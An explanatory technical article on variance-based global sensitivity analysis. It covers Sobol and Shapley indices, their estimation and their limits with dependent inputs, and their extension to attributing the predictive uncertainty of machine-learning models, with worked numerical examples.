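Let Y = f(X₁, …, X_d) be the output of a model with d independent inputs. The Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition rewrites the model as a sum:

f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(X₁, …, X_d).

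The constant f₀ is the average output. The term fᵢ(Xᵢ) = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀ is how far the average output moves once the engineer knows Xᵢ. The term fᵢⱼ is what Xᵢ and Xⱼ do together beyond their separate effects, and it equals E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀. Larger groups follow the same pattern, which gives 2^d terms in all. Because the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

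Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁…d.

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol turned these variances into indices in the early 1990s. The first-order Sobol index is the share of output variance due to one input acting alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The total Sobol index, which Homma and Saltelli added in 1996, is the share due to one input including all its interactions with others:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

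where X₋ᵢ stands for every input except Xᵢ. The conditional variance Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) is the spread that remains in the output when the engineer knows every other input and only Xᵢ can still vary. It usually depends on the values of the other inputs, so the formula averages over them.

The first-order index Sᵢ is also the average fraction of the variance that would disappear if the engineer learned Xᵢ. This follows from the identity Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)], which also splits an ensemble's variance in two.

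In the model Y = X₁ + 2X₁X₂, the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The term X₁ has variance 1, the term 2X₁X₂ has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated, so Var(Y) = 5. Averaging Y over X₂ leaves X₁, which has variance 1, so S₁ = 1/5 = 0.2. Averaging Y over X₁ gives 0 for every value of X₂, so S₂ = 0. The interaction between the inputs accounts for the remaining 0.8 of the variance.

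To calculate the total indices, we first hold X₂ at some value x₂. The output is then (1 + 2x₂)X₁, with variance (1 + 2x₂)², which averages 1 + 4 = 5 over the possible values of x₂, so T₁ = 5/5 = 1. With X₁ held at x₁, the variance is 4x₁², which averages 4, so T₂ = 4/5 = 0.8. The first-order indices add up to 0.2 because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices add up to 1.8 because they count it twice.

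Measuring X₂ first does not reduce the output's variance on average. Learning that X₂ is −0.5 would make the output certain, but learning that X₂ is 1 would raise the variance from 5 to 9, and the average over all values of X₂ stays at 5. Once the engineer has measured X₁, however, X₂ accounts for all the remaining variance. An engineer who saw only the first-order indices would miss this and conclude that X₂ is not worth measuring. Mazo (2026), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, therefore gives the indices separate uses. Engineers use first-order indices to choose what to learn first, and total indices to decide which inputs they can safely fix.

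All of these shares depend on the distributions the engineer chose for the inputs. In Y = X₁ + X₂, with independent inputs of equal variance, each input accounts for half the variance of Y. If the engineer doubles the standard deviation of X₁, its share rises to 0.8, although the model is the same.

### Estimating the indices

Engineers rarely have a formula simple enough to work out the indices by hand, so they estimate them from runs of the model. They draw two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and d columns. For each input i, they build another table, Cᵢ, by copying A and replacing column i with the same column from B.

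Row j of A and row j of Cᵢ now differ only in input i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance, so

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σⱼ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cᵢⱼ))² / Var(Y).

In the example, suppose a row of A is (1, 0.5) and the replacement value for X₂ is 2. The output goes from 2 to 5, and half the squared difference is 4.5. Over many rows this quantity averages 4, which again gives T₂ = 0.8. The first-order index comes from comparing B with Cᵢ, whose rows agree only in input i. Half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance that remains after the engineer learns Xᵢ. Dividing this by Var(Y) and subtracting the result from 1 gives Sᵢ.

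These formulas come from Jansen. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) recommends Jansen's estimator of the total index along with two others. Some older formulas can produce negative total indices, even though a share of variance can't be negative.

The tables A and B require N model runs each, as does each of the d tables Cᵢ, for a total of N(d + 2) runs. With 20 table columns and N = 1,000, that is 22,000 runs. A trained neural network can do this quickly, but a simulation that takes an hour per run would need two and a half years on one machine. According to Ranftl and colleagues, a single run in biomechanics can take hours, days or even weeks. Engineers therefore often fit a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation, and compute the indices from it. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*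 (Iooss, 2017) reports that this approach gives precise estimates with a reasonable amount of computation. The indices then describe the surrogate, so their accuracy for the simulation depends on how well the surrogate fits it.

Treating every pixel of a picture as a separate input would take too many runs. A 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so N = 1,000 would require about 50 million runs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the picture into an 11 × 11 grid and treats each of the 121 regions as one input. Each run fades every region towards a plain background by a random amount. With N = 32, this takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs, or about 6.4 seconds per picture in the paper's timing. The paper uses the method to explain a classifier's prediction, but the same sampling works for any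 number that a model outputs.

The drawback is a coarse map, since each score covers a block of about 20 × 20 pixels. Small samples also make the scores noisy. In a test with a 7 × 7 grid, Fel and colleagues compared the ranking of the regions with a reference ranking from 10,000 runs. The correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 runs and 0.97 after 7,000.

The gap between the two indices can be informative. In a picture of a lynx, the ear tips had a high total index but a low first-order index, because they mattered to the classifier only when an eye was also visible.

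### Why dependent inputs break the scheme

Everything so far assumes that the inputs are independent, but columns in real data rarely are. Large houses, for example, tend to have many rooms. Replacing one column at a time could produce a 500-square-foot house with ten rooms, and the model's output for such a house reveals little about real houses.

Some combinations of input values are impossible. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the example of predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. A turtle carrying eggs must be female, so an engineer can't vary the sex input for that turtle while holding the egg input fixed.

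*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) examines a machine learning model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Sex and passenger class ranked highest in explanations for two individual passengers, but the Sobol indices for the whole model ranked sex among the least important features. Sex may have ranked so low because the software had converted it into two columns, "female" and "male", which are always opposites in the data. Standard sampling varies the two columns separately, which creates passengers who are both or neither and divides the effect of sex between two scores.

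Even if engineers draw only realistic combinations of inputs, they still can't read the indices as shares of the variance, because the terms of the decomposition become correlated and their variances no longer add up to the output's variance. Suppose that Y = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Learning X₁ also gives the engineer information about X₂, so E[Y | X₁] = 1.5X₁, which has variance 2.25, and the first-order index is 2.25/3 = 0.75. The index for X₂ is the same by symmetry, so the two add up to 1.5. If the engineer already knows X₂, the variance left in X₁ is only 0.75, so each total index is 0.75/3 = 0.25. The total index is supposed to include an input's interactions as well as its effect alone, but here it is smaller than the first-order index.

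The effect grows with the correlation. Cho and Joseph (2026) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that both total indices fall to 0 when X₁ and X₂ are perfectly correlated, because neither input adds anything once the other is known. An engineer who used total indices to discard unimportant inputs would discard both.

Statisticians have extended the decomposition to dependent inputs, but Owen and Prieur list two problems with the extension. It requires conditions that fail even for normally distributed inputs with some correlation, and it can give an input a negative share. An input that the model uses could therefore rank below one that it ignores, which gets a share of zero.

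### Shapley effects

In 2014, Art Owen proposed dividing the variance instead by the Shapley value, the averaging rule that SHAP applies to predictions, at first for independent inputs. The inputs join a group one at a time, and each input's share is the average amount it adds to the variance the group explains, taken over every possible order. The variance explained by a group u is Var(E[Y | X_u]). *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) named these shares Shapley effects and analysed them for dependent inputs.

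In the example Y = X₁ + 2X₁X₂, the inputs can be added in two orders. If X₁ comes first, it explains a variance of 1, and X₂ then adds the remaining 4. If X₂ comes first, it explains nothing, and X₁ then adds all 5. X₁ contributes (1 + 5)/2 = 3 on average and X₂ contributes (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so their Shapley effects, as shares of the total variance of 5, are 0.6 and 0.4.

Owen proved that with independent inputs, this amounts to dividing each interaction equally among the inputs involved. X₁ gets its own 0.2 plus half of the 0.8, and X₂ gets the other half. The Shapley effect therefore lies between the first-order and total indices. With dependent inputs it can fall outside that range, but the effects still add up to 1, and none can be negative because adding an input to a group never reduces the variance the group explains.

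| Model | First-order (X₁, X₂) | Total (X₁, X₂) | Shapley (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁ + 2X₁X₂, independent inputs | 0.2, 0 | 1, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Y = X₁ + X₂, correlation 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Y = X₁, with X₂ an exact copy of X₁ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Shapley effects are hard to compute exactly because they average over every order in which the inputs can join, and 20 inputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Song and colleagues therefore estimate the average from a random sample of orders. Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020), reduce the exact calculation to a multiple of 2^k steps for k inputs. 2^k is about a million for 20 inputs, but the calculation is still infeasible for 121 image regions. They add that engineers need Shapley effects only when the inputs are dependent or when the first-order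 and total indices are far apart.

Estimation also requires the distribution of the remaining inputs given any group of known ones. Song and colleagues' method assumes that the engineer can sample from this distribution, which is much harder for house records or pictures than for normally distributed variables.

### Half the credit for a copy

The last row of the table is the most disputed. The model outputs X₁ and never uses X₂, but X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Whichever input is added first explains all the variance and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each half the credit. An unused input also gets some credit when it is only correlated with the one the model uses. Owen and Prieur show that for two normal inputs with correlation ρ, the unused input's share of the variance is ρ²/2, which is 0.405 for a correlation of 0.9.

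Owen and Prieur find it reasonable to give X₁ and X₂ equal credit, because the output can be computed from either one alone. Knowing X₂ therefore helps predict the output as much as knowing X₁ does.

Cho and Joseph consider it a serious flaw that an input the model ignores can receive credit. Copies of an input can also distort the ranking of inputs the model does use. Suppose an output depends equally on two independent inputs, temperature and pressure, and the table records temperature in five identical columns. Pressure gets 0.5 and each temperature column gets 0.1, so pressure seems five times as important as any temperature column.

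*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes a repair that replaces the plain average over orders with a weighted one, so that an input that adds nothing once the others are known gets no credit, as long as the dependence is not perfect. Cho and Joseph give the example of the output X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The Shapley effect of X₃ is 0.2028, but its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

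For an exact copy, however, this rule also gives each column half. The data are the same whichever column the model uses, so no calculation based only on the joint distribution of inputs and outputs can show which one it uses. An engineer who can run the model can find out in two runs, by changing one column between them and leaving the other alone. But this means giving the model a combination of values that never occurs in the data, which Shapley effects were supposed to avoid.

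Whether half credit is a fault therefore depends on what the engineer wants to know. If the engineer is choosing what to measure, it is fair to treat the columns equally, but 0.5 is too low because measuring either one would remove all of the uncertainty. The first-order indices of 1 and 1 are more useful here. Half credit is wrong when the engineer is checking what the model depends on. The output would not change if the sensor behind X₂ failed, so a faithful explanation of the model would assign X₂ zero credit.

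The split between an input and its copy can also depend on which one caused the other. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, note that treating inputs equally can hide known causal relations. They compare the problem to a relay race in which runner A hands over late to runner B, who hands over late to runner C. Their method attributes to B only the delay that B added. By this rule, X₁ gets all the credit if it causes X₂, and X₂ gets all of it if the causation runs the other way, even though the model never reads X₂. The method needs a causal diagram of the inputs, which many datasets lack.

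When an engineer knows that two columns are copies, the practical solution is to treat them as one input and report a single share. The solution is less clear when thirty columns all overlap a little.

### Is variance the right thing to divide?

Variance measures how far the output typically strays from its average, but an engineer may care about the output's median or tails instead. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes Sobol indices as less appropriate for those questions. *sensobol* (2021), which presents software for computing the indices, acknowledges that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output's distribution is highly skewed or has several peaks.

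Suppose the highest water level at a levee each year, measured relative to normal, is A + B. A is +1 or −1 metre with equal probability, and B is a rare surge that adds 5 metres in one year out of a hundred. A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 25 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.25, so A accounts for 80% of the total. But if the levee holds back water up to 3 metres above normal, every flood is due to B.

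Some researchers have replaced variance with measures that compare whole distributions. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) lists several, including Borgonovo's δ, which measures how much the output's distribution changes on average when the engineer learns an input. These measures can detect changes in shape that don't affect the variance, but they would not help with the levee. The δ of A is 0.5 and that of B is about 0.02, because in 99 years out of 100 there is no surge, and learning this barely changes the output's distribution. A better solution is to redefine the output Y as 1 when the levee floods and 0 otherwise, so that B accounts for all of its variance.

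Mazo objects more fundamentally that the pieces of a split variance may not mean anything, and he asks why anyone wants the decomposition. He starts instead from any measure that is zero exactly when the output does not depend on a group of inputs, such as the total Sobol index or certain measures based on quantiles. The inputs need not be independent. But if one input column is an exact copy of another, each is still "superfluous" on its own under his definition, so the engineer has to examine groups of inputs as well as single ones.

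Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that engineers should ask which uncertainties could change a decision. In their example, an engineer chooses between three systems, similar to flood protection, that cost €13, €15 and €17 million. The expected losses from failure are €5.31, €0.84 and €0.12 million, so the middle option has the lowest total expected cost, €15.84 million.

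The strength of the cheapest system does not affect losses under the middle system, which is the chosen option, so its Sobol index for that option is zero. Measuring it could still be well worthwhile. The cheapest system has an expected strength of 10, compared with 12 for the middle one. If tests showed that the cheapest system's strength was also 12, its expected loss would be no more than €0.84 million, and switching to it would save about €2 million. Straub and colleagues recommend scoring each input by its information value, the expected gain from learning it before deciding. The score is in euros, so an engineer can compare it with the price of the measurement, but calculating it requires someone to list the options and put a cost on each outcome.

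A single set of indices can also hide differences between regions of the input space. In Y = X₁ + 2X₁X₂, the total index of X₁ is 1, but when X₂ is −0.5 the output is zero whatever X₁ is. Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, measure these regional differences with an index H, which runs from 0 to 1. They compute a sensitivity profile for each region and average the distances between the profiles. If two inputs have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in one region and 0.2 and 0.8 in another, H is 0.7. When H is high, relying on the global indices alone is risky.

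Kozlova and colleagues, who include Saltelli, present H as a supplement to the usual indices. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) defends variance as a widely understood measure and notes that Sobol indices can separate individual effects from interactions. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) responds to a proposal to replace Sobol indices with a method based on variograms, which describe how outputs differ between inputs a given distance apart. According to Schuler, that comparison found that the newer method complements Sobol indices rather than replacing them, because it lacks a clear definition of importance. A first-order index defines importance as the average reduction in output variance from learning an input's value. This definition holds even when the inputs are dependent and the indices no longer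 add up.

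## How is variance decomposition applied to a learned model's uncertainty?

Sobol indices and Shapley effects divide the part of an output's variance that comes from uncertain inputs. When a learned model stands in for a simulation, its predictions can be wrong even when the engineer knows the inputs exactly. *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) recommends including this error in the sensitivity analysis. This is difficult because Sobol indices require a function with one output for each set of inputs, while a model that reports its uncertainty returns a distribution.

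### Treating the model's error as an input

Du (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning-Based Prediction*, gets round this by adding one more variable, following earlier engineering work. The method starts from a model that returns a mean M(X) and a standard deviation S(X) for each input X. Du uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose standard deviation grows where training examples are sparse. The output is then

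Y = M(X) + U·S(X),

where the auxiliary variable U is standard normal and independent of X. A value of U = 1 means that the true output lies one standard deviation above the model's mean. Once X and U are both fixed, only one output is possible, so U can join the table of inputs as an extra column and receive Sobol indices of its own.

Suppose that X is standard normal and the model predicts a mean of M = 2X with standard deviation S = |X|, so it is less certain about extreme inputs. The variance of the mean is 4. The predicted variance is X², which averages 1, so the total variance is 5.

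- Averaging over U leaves 2X, with a variance of 4. The input alone accounts for 80% of the total.
- Averaging over X leaves U times the average of |X|, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. This has a variance of 0.637, so the model's own uncertainty alone accounts for 12.7%.
- The remaining 0.363, or 7.3%, is the interaction between the two.

The interaction exists because the model is more unsure for some inputs than for others. The interaction's variance always equals the variance of S(X), so it would be zero if S were constant. The total index of U, 20%, is the average of the model's own variance divided by the total variance.

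That 20% is more reliable than its split into 12.7% and 7.3%. The formula Y = 2X + U·X gives the same predictions, since the error for a given X still has a standard deviation of |X|. But the error now averages to zero over X for every value of U, so U alone accounts for none of the variance and the interaction accounts for the whole 20%. When U = 1, the truth is above the model's mean for every input under Du's formula, but under the alternative it is above the mean for positive inputs and below it for negative ones. The model's means and standard deviations don't show which formula is right, because that depends on how its errors at different inputs are related.

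To compute the indices with less computation, Du approximates Y with a polynomial chaos expansion, a linear combination of uncorrelated polynomials in X and U, each with variance 1. The variance of Y is then the sum of the squared coefficients, and each index is the sum of the relevant squares divided by the total.

In Du's first example, a Gaussian process predicts the margin between the yield strength of the metal in a gearbox shaft and the greatest stress on it. With 100 training examples, the force on the shaft accounted for 47.4% of the variance, the yield strength for 39.2% and the model's own uncertainty for 11.9%. The model's share fell from substantial with 30 training examples to negligible with 500.

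In the second example, the output is the temperature at the top edge of a heated copper plate, and the model had 200 training examples. The model's own uncertainty accounted for 11.2% of the variance in temperature, and the plate's height accounted for 29.7%. The temperature had a standard deviation of 20.2 K. Based on these shares, a perfect model would reduce that to about 19.0 K, while holding the plate's height constant would reduce it to about 16.9 K. The engineer would therefore reduce the variance more by controlling the height than by running more simulations to train the model.

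The published figures for the shaft are not quite consistent. The margin is the yield strength minus an independent stress, so it must vary at least as much as the yield strength. Du lists a standard deviation of 30 MPa for the yield strength but reports only 23.5 MPa for the margin. Either the list contains a misprint or the Gaussian process has failed to capture the effect of the yield strength, in which case its real error is larger than its 11.9% share suggests. The method cannot detect such a failure because it takes S(X) as given.

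Engineers can also use auxiliary variables for other sources. *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space* (2026) separates an input's natural variability from uncertainty about its distribution. If a load equals μ + σξ, where ξ is random day-to-day variation, more measurements would help engineers estimate μ and σ more precisely but would not reduce the variation in ξ. Giving each of the three its own index shows how much those measurements could reduce the output's uncertainty.

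*Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) applies Sobol indices to an ensemble of 20 GFlowNets, generative models that build an object step by step and learn to favour objects with high rewards. The method summarises uncertainty in the rewards as two main patterns, which in one test were the overall level of the rewards and the contrast between them. The indices measure how much each of these patterns, rather than each feature, contributes to the variance in the GFlowNets' choices at each step.

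Ranftl and colleagues suggest another way to handle a surrogate's uncertainty, by carrying it through to the indices. An engineer would then see that an input's share is, say, 40% give or take 10 points, and could judge whether the ranking of the inputs is reliable.

### From a population of inputs to one prediction

Du's method describes a population of shafts or plates, but an overseer is usually assessing one case, with X fixed at some x. The mean M(x) is then a constant, so U accounts for all of the variance, S(x)². This attribution is correct but does not show which features make S(x) large.

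The members of an ensemble can disagree about a single input, so their predictions for it have a variance. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides this disagreement among the labels of a classifier. It approximates the mutual information by a sum in which each label contributes the variance of its probability across the members, divided by twice its average probability. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the variance is 0.16 and the average is 0.5 for each label, so each contributes 0.16 nats. The total of 0.32 is close to the exact value of 0.368. An overseer would learn which labels the members disagree about, but not which features are responsible.

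Scoring the features requires varying them. The Sobol method for images by Fel and colleagues fades regions of the picture and divides the resulting variance in the class score among those regions. This explains the class score, not the uncertainty about it. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.99 probability of showing a lynx, but the probability drops sharply when the animal's face is faded. The probability varies widely across the faded copies even though the classifier is almost certain about the original photograph.

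Applying the method to an entropy would solve this, but a Sobol index is never negative, so a high index could mean that a region raises the classifier's uncertainty or that it lowers it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version of their method that would help. It hides each region on its own and sets the sign of the index according to whether the score being explained falls or rises.

The results also depend on how much of the input the method hides. When Fel and colleagues applied it to film reviews, it removed half the words on average and picked out the important words less well than removing one word at a time did. The difference disappeared when the method removed far fewer words.

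### Dividing an entropy

Watson and colleagues use information-theoretic Shapley values to divide the entropy of a single prediction among the features. The method assigns a number to every group of features. In one version, this number is the entropy that remains when only the features in that group are known. A feature's credit is the average amount by which revealing it lowers the entropy, taken over all orders of revealing the features.

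Exclusive-or shows why the averaging matters. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With neither known, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its entropy is 1 bit (0.693 nats). Knowing either flip alone leaves Y at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines it. Whichever feature comes first therefore removes no entropy, and the second removes the whole bit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half a bit, although both would look useless if tested one at a time.

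This version explains how the features reduced the uncertainty from its level before they were known. An overseer may instead want to know why the model is less sure about this case than about most. Watson and colleagues address that question with another version, which they use in all their experiments. It keeps the group's features at their actual values, fills in the others from the data, and averages the model's entropy over the completed inputs. The attributions add up to the entropy of this prediction minus the average entropy over all predictions.

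In the exclusive-or case, this version assigns both features an attribution of zero. Every complete input determines Y, so the entropy is always zero and there is no variation to attribute. More generally, if a model's uncertainty is the same for every patient, all the attributions are zero, however high that uncertainty is.

The method works as intended in the earlier example of a normally distributed outcome with mean X and standard deviation Z, both between 0 and 1. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its standard deviation, so X gets a score of zero. If X and Z are uniformly distributed, Z gets a score of ln Z + 1, which is 0.89 nats when Z is 0.9 and −2.0 nats when Z is 0.05. A positive score means the feature makes this prediction less certain than average.

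This version is more practical because it only requires the model's entropy on complete inputs. The half-bit version requires the distribution of Y given every subset of the features, which a trained model does not normally provide. With 40 features, both versions still involve over 500 billion subsets. Sampling helps because the Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, and there are few very small or very large subsets. Subsets with at most 9 or at least 30 features make up just over 0.1% of the total but carry half the weight.

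Watson and colleagues tested the method on problems where they knew the right answer. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on four standard datasets and then added a little noise to one feature in the test data. The attributions identified the altered feature, even though its values rarely left the range seen in training. In another experiment, five features determined the mean of the outcome and five others determined its variance. The attributions for the variance clustered around zero for the five features that affected only the mean.

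They then deleted data at random from the second experiment to test whether the scores could still identify features worth collecting. With half the entries missing, a feature that affected the variance ranked above one that did not about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores are therefore useful for deciding where to spend a data-collection budget, but they explain individual cases poorly.

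*EXPOSURE* (2026) extends Shapley explanations of uncertainty to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It covers uncertainty from what the agent cannot observe and from randomness in its environment. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, so its explanations cannot show an overseer when the agent has had too little training for its situation.

### Dividing the width of an interval

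Many overseers see uncertainty as a range, such as a house price between $900,000 and $1.04 million. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) divides the width of this range. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the range from a model's errors on data held back from training. If 90% of those errors are below $70,000, the prediction plus or minus $70,000 should contain the true price about 90% of the time. This requires the new cases to resemble the held-back ones, but it does not require the model's own uncertainty estimate to be right. The 90% rate is an average over cases and may not hold for a particular kind of house.

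To find the value of a group of features, Il Idrissi and colleagues train a new model on those features alone and measure the width of its interval. Suppose the interval is $400,000 wide with no features, $220,000 with floor area alone, $340,000 with location alone and $140,000 with both. Area alone narrows it by $180,000 and location alone by $60,000, but both together narrow it by $260,000, which is $20,000 more than the sum. Shapley values split the extra $20,000 equally, giving $190,000 to area and $70,000 to location. The researchers also use proportional Shapley values, which split it in the ratio of the separate effects, here three to one, giving $195,000 to area and $65,000 to location.

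The simplest kind of conformal prediction gives every case an interval of the same width, so every case gets the same explanation. Explaining a single case requires a version whose interval width adapts to the input.

Retraining the model without a feature changes what that feature's score means. In the example with mean X and standard deviation Z, a model trained without X has to guess the mean, so its interval is wider. X gets credit for narrowing the interval, whereas the entropy method gives X a score of zero. The researchers found the same mixture of effects on the mean and variance in their own test, which used 11 features, of which five determined the mean, five the variance and one neither. The attributions for interval width fell between those for the mean and those for the variance. The scores are therefore better for judging what would be lost by removing a feature than for explaining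 why a particular case is uncertain.

The exact calculation requires a model for every subset of the features, or 65,536 models for 16 features. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore sample the orders in which features are added. With 1,000 sampled orders, the calculation for 16 features was ten times as fast, and the estimates approached the exact values as the sample grew. For a dataset on blog comments with 238 features, they used only 50 orders.

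The researchers compared feature rankings on seven real datasets, where the correct ranking is unknown. For concrete strength, the ranking for the interval's width differed from the ranking for the prediction. For engagement with Facebook posts, the ranking for the interval's upper end varied with the type of model and the choice of Shapley rule. The researchers suggest treating agreement between the two Shapley rules as a sign of stability. However, both rules use the same intervals, so their rankings could agree even if the intervals were wrong.

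### Exact values for Gaussian processes

Sampling is unnecessary for some models. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process that is already a sum of separate functions, one for each feature and each combination of features. This model has the same structure as the Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition and also relies on independent features.

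The number of combinations still doubles with each added feature, but the method avoids listing them by using Newton's identities, which turn sums of products into sums of powers. For the numbers 2, 3 and 4, the products of all pairs add up to 6 + 8 + 12 = 26. The same total comes from squaring the sum, subtracting the sum of the squares and halving the result: (81 − 29)/2 = 26. When the method does this for combinations of every size, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features. With 22 features, the method took 0.62 seconds, while direct enumeration took over 2,600 seconds. It handled 100 features in a few seconds.

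The paper presents a global and a local version of its method, and neither directly divides the uncertainty of one prediction. The global version computes Shapley effects, which assign each feature a share of the variance in the model's mean prediction across a population of inputs. This variance does not include the model's uncertainty in its predictions. In tests on artificial data, Shapley effects ranked the influential features better than first-order Sobol indices, which leave out interactions.

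The local version divides a single prediction among the input features and gives each feature's attribution its own variance. For one building in a dataset of energy use, two features had similar average attributions, but one attribution was much more uncertain. The researchers use the joint distribution of the attributions to estimate the probability that one feature matters more than another, which a plain ranking doesn't show.

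The local attributions add up to the prediction, apart from a constant, so their variances and covariances add up to the variance of that sum. These variances and covariances form the same kind of table that Bley and colleagues obtain from an ensemble, and one could use its row sums as an uncertainty attribution. Mohammadi and colleagues can obtain the covariances with a similar amount of computation but do not use them in this way.

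### Several outputs that depend on each other

A forecast of electricity demand may cover twelve periods of the next day, and an error in one period usually goes with errors in its neighbours. Explaining each period separately misses this. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) divides three entropies among the input features: the separate entropy of each output, the sequential entropy of each output once the earlier ones are known, and the joint entropy of all the outputs. The sequential attributions add up to the joint ones. The method also divides the total correlation among the features. This is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, and it measures how strongly the outputs depend on each other.

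Suppose demand in each of two periods has a standard deviation of 1. A single feature, the type of day, determines the correlation between them, which is 0 on half the days and 0.9 on the rest. The feature never changes the uncertainty about either period alone, so its attribution for each period is zero. On a day with a correlation of 0.9, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.81) = 0.83 nats, compared with an average of 0.415 across all days. The feature's attributions on that day are therefore −0.415 for the joint entropy and +0.415 for the total correlation.

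Someone using the forecast can face more risk even when a feature's score is negative, which indicates lower uncertainty. The joint entropy falls because demand in one period helps to predict demand in the other. But the standard deviation of the two periods' total demand rises from 1.41 to 1.95, because the errors no longer cancel. Someone buying electricity for the whole day therefore faces more risk on the days when this feature appears to reduce uncertainty. They could see the dependence from the score for total correlation, but they would have to work out what it means for their purchase.

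Koenen and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial forecast with four features whose roles they set. A feature that changed only the mean received zero in every attribution. A feature that changed only the correlation received zero in the separate attributions but dominated the sequential ones. The formulas guarantee these zeros, so the test mainly shows that the calculation works. In a model of bicycle rentals, the morning temperature on one weekend day reduced the joint uncertainty while strengthening the dependence between times of day. Whether a day was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the joint uncertainty.

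They also compared two electricity forecasters, DeepAR and Chronos, on 100 forecasts. They trained DeepAR on the data but used Chronos, a general-purpose model, without further training. The two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.127 and 0.13 respectively. Dependence between periods made up a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos than for DeepAR. However, two ways of estimating the entropies gave substantially different shares for Chronos, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

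These attributions were coarse and required a lot of computation. The researchers combined 87 inputs into six groups, such as the last 24 hours of demand, and each explanation still took 1.6 million simulations (64 combinations × 25 fill-ins × 1,000 simulated days). The method also explains whatever uncertainty the forecaster outputs, without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Separating them requires a forecaster that does so itself, for example by using dropout.

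## When do gradients and variance decomposition give different answers?

A gradient measures how much a number would change if one input changed slightly. A variance share measures what fraction of the number's variance would disappear, on average, if the input's value were known. Engineers call the first a local sensitivity analysis and the second a global one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that the plain gradient map, one of the first explanation methods for neural networks, is a local sensitivity analysis.

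The two methods also usually explain different quantities. Gradient methods start from the uncertainty score for one case, such as an entropy, while Sobol indices divide up the variance of an output over many cases. But both work on any number that a model computes smoothly from its inputs, so they are easiest to compare on the same output Y.

### Where the two agree

Suppose that Y = 3X₁ + X₂, where the inputs are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 4. The gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, which makes X₁ look three times as important as X₂. But the variance of Y is 3² × 1² + 1² × 4² = 9 + 16 = 25, and X₂ accounts for 64% of it. The two answers differ because the gradient leaves out how uncertain each input is. In any linear model with independent inputs, multiplying the square of each partial derivative by the variance of its input gives that input's contribution to the output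 variance.

First-order error propagation applies the same calculation to curved models. The engineer computes the gradient at the measured values and treats the model as if it were linear around them:

Var(Y) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² × Var(Xᵢ).

In the earlier example Y = X₁ + 2X₁X₂, the gradient at any point is (1 + 2x₂, 2x₁). If an engineer measures X₁ as 2 and X₂ as 1, each with a standard error of 0.1, the gradient is (3, 4) and the contributions to the variance are 0.09 and 0.16. Their sum, 0.25, is close to the exact variance of 0.2504. The two methods agree here because the errors are small enough that the model is nearly linear over their range.

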